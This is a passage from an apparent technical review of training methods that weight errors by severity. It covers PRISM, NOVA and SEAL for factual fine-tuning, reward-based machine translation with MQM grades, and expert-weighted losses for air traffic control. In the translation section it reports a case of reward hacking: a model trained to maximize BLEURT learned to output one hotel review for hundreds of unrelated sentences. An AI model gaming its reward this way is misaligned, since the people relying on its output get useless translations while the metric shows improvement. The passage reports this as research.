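Few of these studies measured factual errors. Yu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *InfoSFT* (2026), which emphasizes tokens of intermediate probability, mainly tested mathematics, programming and reasoning. In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) added a second training stage on the final answer alone. This puts weight on the part of the text that users rely on most, but they scored the model on whether its answers were correct and correctly formatted. Wang and colleagues' medical questions test knowledge,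 but their scoring treats all wrong answers the same.

In an earlier paper, *Towards Faithful Dialogs via Focus Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave more weight to tokens related to a passage that the model was supposed to use, measuring relatedness by the similarity of embeddings. In tests on conversations about such passages, overlap with the passage rose from 59.2 to 65.1. The score on Q², which uses automatically generated questions and answers to check whether a reply agrees with the passage, rose from 79.5 to 82.6. They marked the gain in overlap as statistically significant, but not the gain in Q², which is the better measure of factual error.

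### Facts that the model does not know

True statements in the training data can still cause hallucinations. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that teaching a model new facts in fine-tuning makes it less accurate about facts it learned earlier, mainly because similar pieces of knowledge interfere with one another. Keeping the model's predictions close to its earlier ones reduced the drop in accuracy.

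Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, changed the training answers instead. Their most successful method keeps only the claims in each answer that the model can recall consistently before fine-tuning. This reduced false claims in two tests of factual writing and helped the models decline questions they could not answer. However, the method would also remove a true and important warning if the model had never seen it.

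NOVA and SEAL, two methods from 2025, are also meant to avoid training a model to assert facts it hasn't learned. NOVA removes unfamiliar examples from the training data. To find them, it samples several answers to each prompt from the model, measures how far they agree, and tests whether the training answer has the same meaning as the largest group of them. SEAL keeps the examples but adds a special rejection token to the vocabulary. The model can move probability to that token when the training text contains something it hasn't learned, and an extra term in the loss discourages it from doing so needlessly. During generation, SEAL penalizes risky continuations, where the rejection token has a high probability.

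### How PRISM weights doubtful claims

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) work with individual facts inside an answer. They kept about 266,000 examples of real users' prompts with answers written by DeepSeek-V3. A program extracted 3.3 million atomic facts from the answers, marked the words that express them, and recorded 867,000 cases in which one fact relies on another.

Each sentence $j$ gets a risk score $r_j$ from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). A sentence that relies on a doubtful one takes over its risk if that is higher than its own:

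$$\tilde r_j=\max\Big(r_j,\ \max_{j'\to j} r_{j'}\Big),\qquad w=1-\tilde r_j$$

The arrow means that sentence $j$ relies on sentence $j'$, and $w$ is the support weight. Suppose an answer says that a drug slows the heart (risk 0.6), that patients on it should therefore avoid exercise (0.1), and that a doctor should approve any training plan for that reason (0.1). The second sentence's risk rises to 0.6 because it relies on the first. The formula uses original scores, so risk passes down only one step. The third sentence relies only on the second, whose original score was 0.1, so its risk stays at 0.1.

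For words in doubtful claims, PRISM adds what Xu and colleagues call a complement loss, $-\log(1-p)$. This is the unlikelihood loss applied to the word in the training text. PRISM multiplies it by $1-w$, so more doubtful claims get a larger penalty, and by an overall factor $\lambda$ of 0.1.

Two conditions, or gates, decide whether the penalty applies at all. First, the word in the text must be the model's most likely choice. Second, it must remain so after a hypothetical adjustment that multiplies its probability $p$ by $w$ and scales up all the other probabilities to fill the gap. If $q$ is the probability of the strongest rival, the second gate opens when

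$$p\,w\;\ge\; q\,\frac{1-p\,w}{1-p}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.7 and $q$ is 0.2.

| | Support weight 0.5 | Support weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted probability of the word | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Adjusted probability of the rival | 0.2 × 0.65 / 0.3 = 0.43 | 0.2 × 0.44 / 0.3 = 0.29 |
| Gate | closed | open |
| Multiplier $1-w$ | none, as the gate is closed | 0.2 |

Xu and colleagues added the second gate to stop the penalty from steering the model toward a different sentence. Oddly, this means PRISM penalizes mildly doubtful claims but not completely unsupported ones. In this example, the gate opens only if the support weight $w$ is at least 0.57. When a claim has no support, $w$ is 0, so the adjusted probability is 0 and the gate stays closed for every value of $p$.

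Even when the gate is open, the penalty is weak. By the published formulas, the ordinary loss still raises the same word's score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.3 here. The penalty lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014. If one token in three belongs to a factual claim, the reduction is about 0.04, because the program averages the penalty over those tokens only. In that case, the model would still learn the doubtful claim at about 86 percent of the normal speed, and would end up giving the word a probability of about 94 percent instead of 100.

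### PRISM against the alternatives

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with each method, using their own slightly modified versions of SEAL and NOVA. The first number in each cell is the average score on three factual tests, and the second is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
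|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.01 / 75.35 | 72.98 / 73.86 | 71.47 / 47.31 |
| SEAL | 72.96 / 76.09 | 75.04 / 77.19 | 71.42 / 46.99 |
| NOVA | 74.35 / 74.11 | 74.89 / 77.78 | 67.15 / 49.14 |
| PRISM | 74.49 / 77.06 | 75.73 / 77.78 | 72.91 / 47.97 |

PRISM has the best factual average on all three models. It beats ordinary fine-tuning by 0.48, 2.75 and 1.44 points. On the two Qwen models, it beats the best of the other methods by 0.14 and 0.69 points.

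The largest gain is somewhat doubtful. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B did worse than the smaller Qwen3 4B on the factual average, and it scored only 45.7 on following instructions, compared with 60.8 for the smaller model. With SEAL, NOVA or PRISM, the 8B model scored 61 or 62 on following instructions. It is at least as likely that the one ordinary run went badly as that three quite different methods all fixed the same weakness. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no significance tests, so readers can't check which explanation is right.

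Their test of different values of $\lambda$ on Qwen3 4B gives some idea of how much scores vary:

| $\lambda$ | Factual average | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 74.01 | 60.81 |
| 0.01 | 73.65 | 53.42 |
| 0.1 | 74.49 | 63.40 |
| 0.5 | 73.81 | 51.76 |
| 1.0 | 74.10 | 54.53 |

A penalty factor of 0.01 should change very little, yet the instruction-following score fell by more than seven points. At 0.1 the score rose above the starting point, and at 0.5 it fell by almost 12 points. This looks more like random variation between runs than a response to the penalty. If so, a gain of 0.48 points in the factual average means little. The value 0.1 was also the best of four on the same tests used in the main comparison, which slightly favors PRISM.

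The simplest alternative is masking, which leaves the doubtful claims in the text but excludes them from the ordinary loss. It appears only in a test of PRISM's components on the smallest model, where its factual average was 73.84, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty without masking scored 74.33. A control with shuffled risk scores, like the shuffled digits in the work on numbers, would have tested whether penalizing random claims works as well, in which case the 3.3 million extracted facts would have contributed nothing.

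The factual tests also measure something narrower than truthfulness. PopQA and TriviaQA have the model answer short questions using five retrieved passages. In the third test, a program called HHEM judges whether a reference text supports the answer. On Qwen3 8B, PopQA improved by 5.9 points and TriviaQA by 2.0, but HHEM by only 0.3. PRISM may therefore have helped this model find answers in a passage more than it stopped the model from inventing things. Its effect remains untested on long answers written from memory, where one false claim can lead to another, although that problem motivated passing risk between sentences.

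### Doubt without severity

PRISM's risk score estimates whether a claim lacks support. If an answer gives a poet's birthplace and the maximum dose of a painkiller, and both sentences have a risk of 0.2, the penalty treats them alike. Loss truncation uses the loss as a rough sign of unreliability, and if both sentences are in the same example, it drops both or neither. MiLe Loss and *Rho-1* measure something closer to informativeness, which is how much the model could still learn from a token. In the note about nurse Achterberg, these two methods would probably put the most weight on the surname.

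None of the tests counted harmful errors separately. Flores and Cohan's rate goes up by the same amount for a wrong publication date as for an invented medical condition, and it counts a summary with three unsupported names the same as a summary with one.

Of these methods, PRISM would be the easiest to adapt because it already works with separate claims. A designer could multiply $1-w$ by a rating of the harm each claim would do if it were false, so that the dose counted 20 times as much as the birthplace. Someone would have to rate millions of claims. The designer would also have to remove the second gate, which would otherwise exempt a dose with no support at all, however dangerous it was.

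## Translation: from whole-sentence scores to graded errors

Machine translation has something close to the severity ratings that PRISM lacks. For one 2021 study, professional translators marked the errors in about 34,000 translated passages and graded how serious each one was. Researchers have since trained translation models on such grades.

Before error grades existed, researchers trained models on a single score for each translation. Their work shows how strongly the result of training depends on the choice of score.

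### The expected cost of a translation

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced cross-entropy with a sequence-level objective, which scores a complete output instead of each token. Let $x$ be the source sentence, $y^*$ a translation written by a person (the reference), and $\Delta(y,y^*)$ the cost of producing $y$ instead. Training minimizes the expected cost, or risk:

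$$R=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y,y^*)$$

Suppose the reference is "The nurse reduced the dose" and three candidate translations have the same probabilities that models A and B gave in the single-word example. The table compares two ways of setting the cost. The first uses the share of reference words missing from the output. The second assigns 5 to a reversal and 0 to a synonym.

| Translation | Model A | Model B | Cost by missing words | Cost by severity |
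|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse reduced the dose | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The nurse lowered the dose | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The nurse increased the dose | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Expected cost for model A | | | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost for model B | | | 0.12 | 2.5 |

With the first cost, the two models are again equal. One training step changes a translation's raw score in proportion to the translation's probability multiplied by the expected cost minus the translation's own cost. In model A, the first cost reduces the score of "lowered" by 0.040 and that of "increased" by only 0.008. The second cost raises the score of "lowered" by 0.25 and reduces that of "increased" by 0.45.

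Minimum risk training also has a different optimum from cross-entropy, one that puts all the probability on the translation with the lowest expected loss rather than matching the frequencies in the training texts. The model therefore learns to write directly the translation that minimum Bayes risk decoding would select from many drafts.

No program can list every possible translation, so Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 per sentence. They also raised each probability to the power of 0.005 before rescaling, which gave the candidates almost equal weight. A translation a million times less likely than another still got 93 percent as much weight.

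### When the metric is wrong

Shen and colleagues mostly used BLEU as the score. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference, so it treats "lowered" and "increased" alike in the nurse example. On one Chinese-English test set, BLEU rose from 35.1 to 40.4. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which model had produced which. One preferred the new model's translation in 54 percent of pairs and the old model's in 22 percent, and the other preferred them in 53 and 25 percent.

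The choice of training metric made a large difference. When Shen and colleagues trained on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, TER improved from 60.9 to 53.8 (lower is better). BLEU stayed about the same, and NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for informative word sequences, fell from 8.26 to 6.02.

Later metrics use neural networks to compare meanings, which should help with synonyms. But a model trained to maximize such a metric can learn to produce bad translations that the metric wrongly scores highly. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English-German model to maximize BLEURT, a neural metric. The model began to translate unrelated sentences as the same German hotel review, which praised the location and the helpful staff. It produced this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a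 nearly identical one for another 386. Its BLEURT score rose by 15 percent, while its BLEU score fell to zero.

This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation data and suspect that this contributed to the problem. They got better results by adding the ordinary loss or combining several metrics.

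Newer reward models can fail too. In *GRRM* (2026), training with one of the reward models tested caused translation quality to collapse, whether or not the translation model reasoned before answering.

### Fewer invented translations

The best evidence that minimum risk training reduces serious errors is in Wang and Sennrich's *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). They trained German-English models on medical texts and tested them on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

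The ordinary model translated a German sentence meaning "We found him" as "Do not pass it". It translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like text from a medicine leaflet.

| Model | Hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects | BLEU on medical texts |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 35% | 58.3 |
| Then minimum risk training | 29% | 58.4 |
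| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 33% | 58.9 |
| Then minimum risk training | 26% | 58.8 |

Both reductions were statistically significant, with 500 translations checked per model. On medical texts, only 1 or 2 percent of the ordinary models' translations were hallucinations, so BLEU did not reflect the improvement. But some of the reduction came from worse fluency. In the verse about deniers, the new model produced "Do not apply to dleugner", which is still wrong but no longer counts as a hallucination. Wang and Sennrich reasonably prefer this kind of error because a reader can see that something went wrong.

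The training loss in this experiment was based on BLEU, so weighting errors by severity can't explain the improvement. Wang and Sennrich attribute it to training on the model's own output, since teacher forcing can make a model rely too much on the preceding words. After the first few words, their ordinary model gave random medical sentences about the same probability as the correct translation. Minimum risk training widened the gap between those probabilities.

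### Does the reward matter?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether models learn from the reward at all. Training a German-English model with a reward based on BLEU raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward should have no effect on average. But each update raises the probability of the words the model has just sampled, and these are mostly words that were already probable. Over a limited number of updates, those words can therefore become more probable regardless of their quality. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

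They also simulated how long training takes to correct a wrong first choice. Within 100,000 steps, the right word rose to first place only if it had started in second. When their translation model ranked the right word too low, the word was in fourth place or lower about half the time. This matters for confident reversals, since a model that almost never writes "reduced" will rarely get a reward for it. They also proved that the sampled version of minimum risk training can settle on probabilities that don't minimize the expected cost.

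Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test and got a different result. Their first model had already been trained on the data used for the rewards, and their second on a different collection of texts. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Training | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
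| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, one sample | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The reward matters when the model has something to learn from it, but even a good reward changes little on familiar data. This may explain why Choshen and colleagues saw no difference. A severity-based reward might also do little for a model that has already learned from the same examples.

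Both papers measured success mainly by BLEU. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, mentions an earlier system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up when people judged the translations.

### How translators grade errors

In the 2021 study, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted a grading scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Translators read the source and its translation in the context of the whole document. They highlight each error, choose a category such as accuracy or style, and assign a severity. The score of a passage is the sum of these weights:

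| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| The whole passage is too garbled to mark separate errors | 25 |
| Other major errors | 5 |
| Minor errors | 1 |
| Minor punctuation errors | 0.1 |
| Matters of taste | 0 |

Freitag and colleagues chose the weights to compare translation systems, without estimating how much damage a major error does. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking of the systems and clear differences among them.

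Many MQM schemes have a "critical" level above "major", which would have been useful for measuring harm. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on the context and they expected translators to disagree about it. This is sensible for comparing general translation systems, but it means that a wrong dose in a prescription and a wrong color in a novel can both count as 5.

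The category of major errors is broad in other ways. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) quotes instructions that define it as "Seriously changed meaning, difficult to read, decreases usability". A sentence that is hard to read can therefore receive the same penalty as one that reverses a fact. Five unnatural word choices also add up to the same penalty as one reversal.

Freitag and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by separately reporting how much major and minor errors contributed to the total score. For Chinese-English, minor errors contributed 0.74 points to the score of the best human translation and 0.79 to that of the best machine translation. Major errors contributed 2.71 points to the human score and 4.26 to the machine score, so they accounted for nearly all of the machine's disadvantage.

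WMT, the conference that runs the main annual comparison of translation systems, has since replaced MQM with a simpler scheme, according to *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026). Annotators still mark the severity of each error but no longer its type, which will make it harder to separate false statements from badly written ones in the new data.

### Learning from marked errors

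Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, used MQM annotations directly in fine-tuning. Their method, Training with Annotations, starts from about 28,000 English-German translations that other systems had submitted to WMT in 2020 and 2021. It uses the ordinary loss on correct text before the first error. On each marked error, it uses an unlikelihood loss multiplied by the severity weight $w$:

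$$L_{\text{error}}=-|w|\log(1-p_{\text{span}})$$

Here $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability that the model writes the entire marked span, which is the product of its token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues explain why they did not simply penalize every token. Suppose a translation says "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "adversity", and the tokenizer splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". The mistake is to write "dis". Once that is on the page, "guise" is the right way to continue. If the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.4 and "guise" 0.99, one training step reduces their raw scores by these amounts, before multiplication by $w$:

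| Token | Separate token losses | Loss on the whole span |
|---|---|---|
| dis | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| guise | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A separate loss for each token would mostly teach the model not to finish the word. The span loss puts nearly all of the correction on the choice that caused the error, without hand-written rules for finding that choice.

But multiplying probabilities can cancel the severity weights. Suppose the model gives each token in an error a probability of 0.8. A minor error of two tokens then has a span probability of 0.64 and a loss of 1.02. A major error of ten tokens has a span probability of 0.11 and a loss of only 0.57, even with a weight of 5. If a whole passage of 39 tokens is wrong, the loss is below 0.01 even with the original weight of 25.

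Zhang and colleagues reduced that weight to 5, so a garbled passage counts no more than any other major error. This probably made little difference, because the loss formula penalizes the repetition of one exact error, and a model is unlikely to repeat a long error word for word.

The method also ignores correct text after the first error, although it still penalizes later errors. If a translation wrongly begins "The nurse increased the dose", the rest of the sentence continues from an error, and learning to continue from it may be irrelevant or even harmful. The rule doesn't depend on severity, so an early punctuation error removes as much correct text from the ordinary loss as a reversal of meaning in the same place.

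### The gains and the missing control

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 602 million parameters for English-German and Chinese-English translation. They measured quality with two automatic metrics, MetricX (lower is better) and COMET (higher is better). For preference training, they used DPO, which raises the probability of the better translation in a pair relative to the worse one. They used the total of the translators' grades to decide which translation was better.

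| Training | English-German, MetricX | English-German, COMET | Chinese-English, MetricX | Chinese-English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| Preference training | 3.792 | 0.455 | 4.072 | 0.113 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |

Training with Annotations was clearly best for English-German, where preference training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning even though it used the grades. For Chinese-English, Training with Annotations tied with preference training for first place on MetricX and did much better on COMET. Showing the model where a translation goes wrong seems to help more than showing it which translation is worse.

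When Zhang and colleagues added human reference translations to the data, filtering out translations with marked errors came close to matching Training with Annotations. Ordinary fine-tuning on all of this data gave an English-German MetricX score of 3.159. Fine-tuning only on the references and the translations without marked errors lowered the score to 2.950, and Training with Annotations lowered it to 2.882. The filter therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement without using error severity.

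They also added the parts of the method one at a time, without the reference translations. The table shows MetricX scores.

| Training | English-German | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all text | 3.573 | 4.253 |
| Leave marked errors out of the loss | 3.488 | 4.120 |
| Add the span loss on errors | 3.325 | 4.088 |
| Ignore correct text after the first error | 2.944 | 4.091 |

For English-German, about 60 percent of the gain came in the last step, which doesn't use severity. The weights affect only the span loss, which contributed 0.163 of the total gain of 0.629 when added in this order. Even that contribution may have little to do with the weights. One more run with $w$ set to 1 for every error would have shown whether the grades helped, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do one.

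It is also unclear from the scores which errors became rarer. MetricX is a program trained to predict MQM scores. Even if it predicted them perfectly, a drop of 0.63 could mean one fewer major error in every eight translations, or two fewer minor errors in every three. It was also trained on the 2020 and 2021 annotations that Zhang and colleagues used for fine-tuning, so it may favor their method. COMET, which was not trained on those annotations, also showed an improvement. But it too gives only an overall score, and no translator checked the final output.

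### Turning grades into rewards

Training with Annotations learns from errors in a fixed set of translations. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) instead has the model write new translations and gives it a reward for every token. A program called xCOMET marks the errors and classifies them as minor, major or critical, and a severity map converts these labels into numbers.

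Ramos and colleagues compared five maps on an English-French model with 1.3 billion parameters. The COMET scores here come from a later version, whose scale goes up to 100. The row above COMET, calculated from the maps, shows how much more reward the model loses for a critical error than for a minor one.

| | Binary | Standard grades | Reversed standard | Gradual | Reversed gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
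| Correct | 1 | 0 | 25 | 8 | −1 |
| Minor error | −1 | −1 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Major error | −1 | −5 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Critical error | −1 | −25 | 0 | 1 | −8 |
| Critical loss divided by minor loss | 1 | 25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 7 |
| COMET | 85.87 | 85.97 | 82.20 | 87.17 | 85.90 |

Fine-tuning without rewards scored 86.01, so the standard grades brought no improvement on this measure. Only the gradual map, which Ramos and colleagues designed themselves, clearly helped. They conclude that large jumps between rewards make training unstable and that a map should change smoothly between levels.

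The gradual map, the most successful one, also removes most of the difference in severity between errors. Replacing a correct word with a minor error loses 4 points, with a major error 6 and with a critical error 7, compared with 1, 5 and 25 under the standard grades.

This doesn't prove that severity is useless. The reversed standard map reduces the differences even more and gave by far the worst result. The maps also differ in the size and sign of their rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of severity. A better test would vary only the penalties for major and critical errors between maps.

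The sign of the rewards could matter because the model can change how many words a translation has. Under the gradual map, even a word with a critical error earns 1 point, more than the model would get by omitting it. Under the standard grades, no word earns more than zero, so omitting a difficult phrase carries no penalty unless xCOMET detects the omission and marks it on another word.

Ramos and colleagues used the gradual map to improve three models' automatic scores. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Tower model scored 74.66 on COMET for English-German, compared with 72.18 after fine-tuning and 72.73 when xCOMET gave one reward for the whole translation.

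People saw a smaller difference. Two professional translators rated English-German translations of 200 texts from 2018 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Preference training | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| One reward per translation | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| A reward for each token | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

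Both forms of reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning, but rewards for each token were no better than a single reward for the whole translation. Token rewards had earned higher automatic scores, with a COMET score of 88.27 against 87.18 for whole-translation rewards on the same test set. In a second evaluation, on texts from 2024 that included much longer passages, token rewards scored 82.6 against 80.3, with the clearest advantage on long texts. This supports the idea that a model learns more from a long translation if the rewards show where the errors are. But the translators gave overall ratings, and Ramos and colleagues did not count major errors.

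### What machine-made labels miss

Reinforcement learning needs grades for every new translation, far more than people can provide. Programs therefore do the grading, and they often mark the wrong words.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro examples of human annotations and asking it to mark errors. They then had people annotate the same translations. Only 14 percent of the characters Gemini marked were inside a human-marked error, and it marked 29 percent of the characters people had marked. F1, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 100, was 19.14. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to learn from human annotations instead.

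Human annotators also disagree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that pairs of MQM annotators had an agreement of 0.584 for English-German and 0.412 for Chinese-English, where 1 is perfect. These figures aren't comparable with F1, but they mean that no program could match every annotator.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested newer automatic annotators and counted severe errors separately. The table gives percentages, except for F1.

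| | GEMBA-MQM | MQM-AE |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for all errors | 27.0 | 31.4 |
| All errors found | 19.9 | 22.2 |
| Severe errors found | 39.6 | 42.9 |
| Severe labels that matched a major error | 51.1 | 64.4 |

Both programs found severe errors about twice as often as errors in general, which favors training on severity, but they missed more than half of the severe ones. If a program misses 57 percent of major errors, the average penalty for a major error falls from 5 to about 2.1. The program also penalizes some correct text.

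Exaggerated severity causes a different problem. In an example from *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026), a Chinese translation described a user interface in correct but unnatural words. A person marked two minor errors, for a total of 2, while an unadapted language model marked most of the sentence as one major error, for a total of 5. Training on the model's label would give style the emphasis that the designer had meant to reserve for meaning. After the model was trained further on annotations selected from its own output, its ratio of major to minor errors was much closer to that of human annotators. This is encouraging, but a model can have the right ratio and still label the wrong errors as major.

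Random mistakes in the labels would mainly slow training down. Labels that consistently miss one kind of error are worse, because the model gets full credit every time it makes that error.

### Average scores and mistranslated names

The most prominent successor in 2026 is TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models from Google. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 models on translations and then using reinforcement learning with five rewards. One reward comes from a program that marks error spans and applies the standard MQM weights to their tokens. The others measure overall quality, overlap with a reference, naturalness and general abilities.

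Ramos and colleagues found no gain from the standard weights. In TranslateGemma, these weights form only part of the reward, and the training program rescales the combined signal before each update, which should soften the jumps between grades. The Google team did not test the models without this reward, so its contribution is unknown.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, the Google team had professional translators mark and grade errors in the output. The table compares the largest TranslateGemma model with the original Gemma 3 model of the same size in five of the ten language pairs. Lower scores are better.

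| Language pair | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English-Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English-Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English-German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Czech-German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Japanese-English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

TranslateGemma did better in seven of the ten pairs, and its average score fell from 6.4 to 5.9. MetricX, an automatic metric, improved in all 55 language pairs tested, including English-German, where it fell from 1.63 to 1.19 although the translators found no improvement. A version of MetricX was also one of the training rewards, so the model could improve its MetricX score without improving its translations as much.

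The Japanese-English result is the most relevant to factual errors. The Google team traced the decline to mistranslated names of people, places and other entities, while other categories of error improved. A translation with a wrong name can still be fluent, and the two rewards trained on translation quality did not use a reference translation, which would have contained the right name. The automatic labels may have missed these errors, although the report doesn't establish the cause of the decline.

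*PAMT* (2026) rewards smaller parts of the output without grading errors. It trains models that reason before they translate, and rewards each reasoning step that makes the reference translation more predictable. This may identify the useful steps, but a step that prevents a reversal earns a larger reward only if it also makes the reference much more predictable.

None of the three projects that trained on severity grades reported whether major errors became rarer. Zhang and colleagues relied on automatic scores, Ramos and colleagues collected overall ratings, and the Google team published only total error scores. The 1.8-point increase for Japanese-English could mean 36 more major errors per 100 passages, or 180 more minor ones. Google's translators assigned a severity to every error they marked, so the team could find out by counting major and minor errors separately, as Freitag and colleagues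 did in 2021.

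## Air traffic control: weights set by controllers

Chang and colleagues came closer than any of the translation projects to a direct test of severity weights. They fine-tuned the same model twice, once with plain cross-entropy and once with weights based on air traffic controllers' ratings, and compared the two versions on 500 radio transmissions.

Controllers direct aircraft by voice. The pilot repeats the safety-related parts of each instruction (the readback), and the controller listens for mistakes. *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), a paper Pakistan presented at a meeting of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, lists confused callsigns, accents and heavy workload among the reasons this check fails. When it fails, aircraft can enter a runway without permission or fly too close together. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2024 runway collision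 at Haneda airport in Tokyo, where a message about the order of departures was mistaken for permission to enter the runway.

In the main experiment, the model received a transcript of each transmission. It had to list the actions, such as a change of altitude, and label each piece of the text, such as the aircraft's callsign or its new heading (compass direction). Five controllers had labeled the test set by hand.

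### From ratings to weights

Forty controllers, 30 from China and five each from Singapore and India, rated from 0 to 10 how severe it would be to miss or misunderstand each type of information. Chang and colleagues divided each type's average rating by the highest average and grouped the results into a few levels.

| Information | Average rating | Divided by the highest | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
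| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Callsign | 8.78 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Taxiway | 6.67 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| Waypoint | 6.65 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Condition | 5.10 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Frequency | 3.90 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

A condition, such as "after passing RIVER", tells the pilot when or within what limits to act. The controllers disagreed about conditions more than about anything else in the table.

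The ratings also depend on how the question is asked. When the survey described specific mistakes, the same controllers rated a heading error (8.20) as worse than a callsign error (7.20), which reverses the order in the table. Ratings vary with the setting too. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), a study of ground traffic, surveyed five tower controllers in Beijing. Conditions got a weight of 0.95, almost as high as callsigns, and frequencies got 0.30. The higher weight for conditions makes sense because dropping a restriction on the ground can put an aircraft on an occupied runway. Anyone who reuses expert weights in a different setting should first ask the experts there.

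Mistakes with low weights still matter. CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, requires pilots to read back frequencies and speeds, as well as runways and headings.

The training objective multiplies the loss at each token by a weight $\alpha_i$ and divides by the total weight:

$$L=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,(-\log p_i)}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the correct token. Because of the division, the weights change only how much each token counts relative to the others. Chang and colleagues give the order of the weights for this task but not their values. Altitude, heading, callsign and runway come first, then waypoints and taxiways, then frequency, speed and the rest. These are position weights, so they don't distinguish a small error in altitude from a large one.

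### A score for complete instructions

With an ordinary weighted average, a model that gets several easy items right can still score well after missing the altitude. Chang and colleagues therefore used a score called AR-Geo, which is based on a weighted geometric mean. For each action, let $w_i$ be the weight of an item and $m_i$ be 1 if the model labeled it correctly and 0 if not:

$$\text{AR-Geo}=\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\log(m_i+0.00001)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

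The small constant avoids the logarithm of zero. If the model misses the action itself, the score is 0.

Suppose a controller tells an aircraft to descend to 24,000 feet after passing RIVER. The weights are 1.0 for the callsign, 1.0 for the altitude and 0.5 for the condition, which add up to 2.5. If the model misses only the altitude, the missing share is 1.0/2.5 = 0.4, and the score is $0.00001^{0.4}=0.01$.

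| Missing item | Weighted average | AR-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Condition | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Altitude | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The protection against offsetting works only within one action. When a transmission contains several actions, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by severity (1.0 for altitude changes and 0.3 for contact instructions). If the same transmission also tells the pilot to contact another controller, and the model gets that part right, the score rises from 0.01 to 0.24 despite the missed altitude. About 38 percent of the test transmissions contain more than one action.

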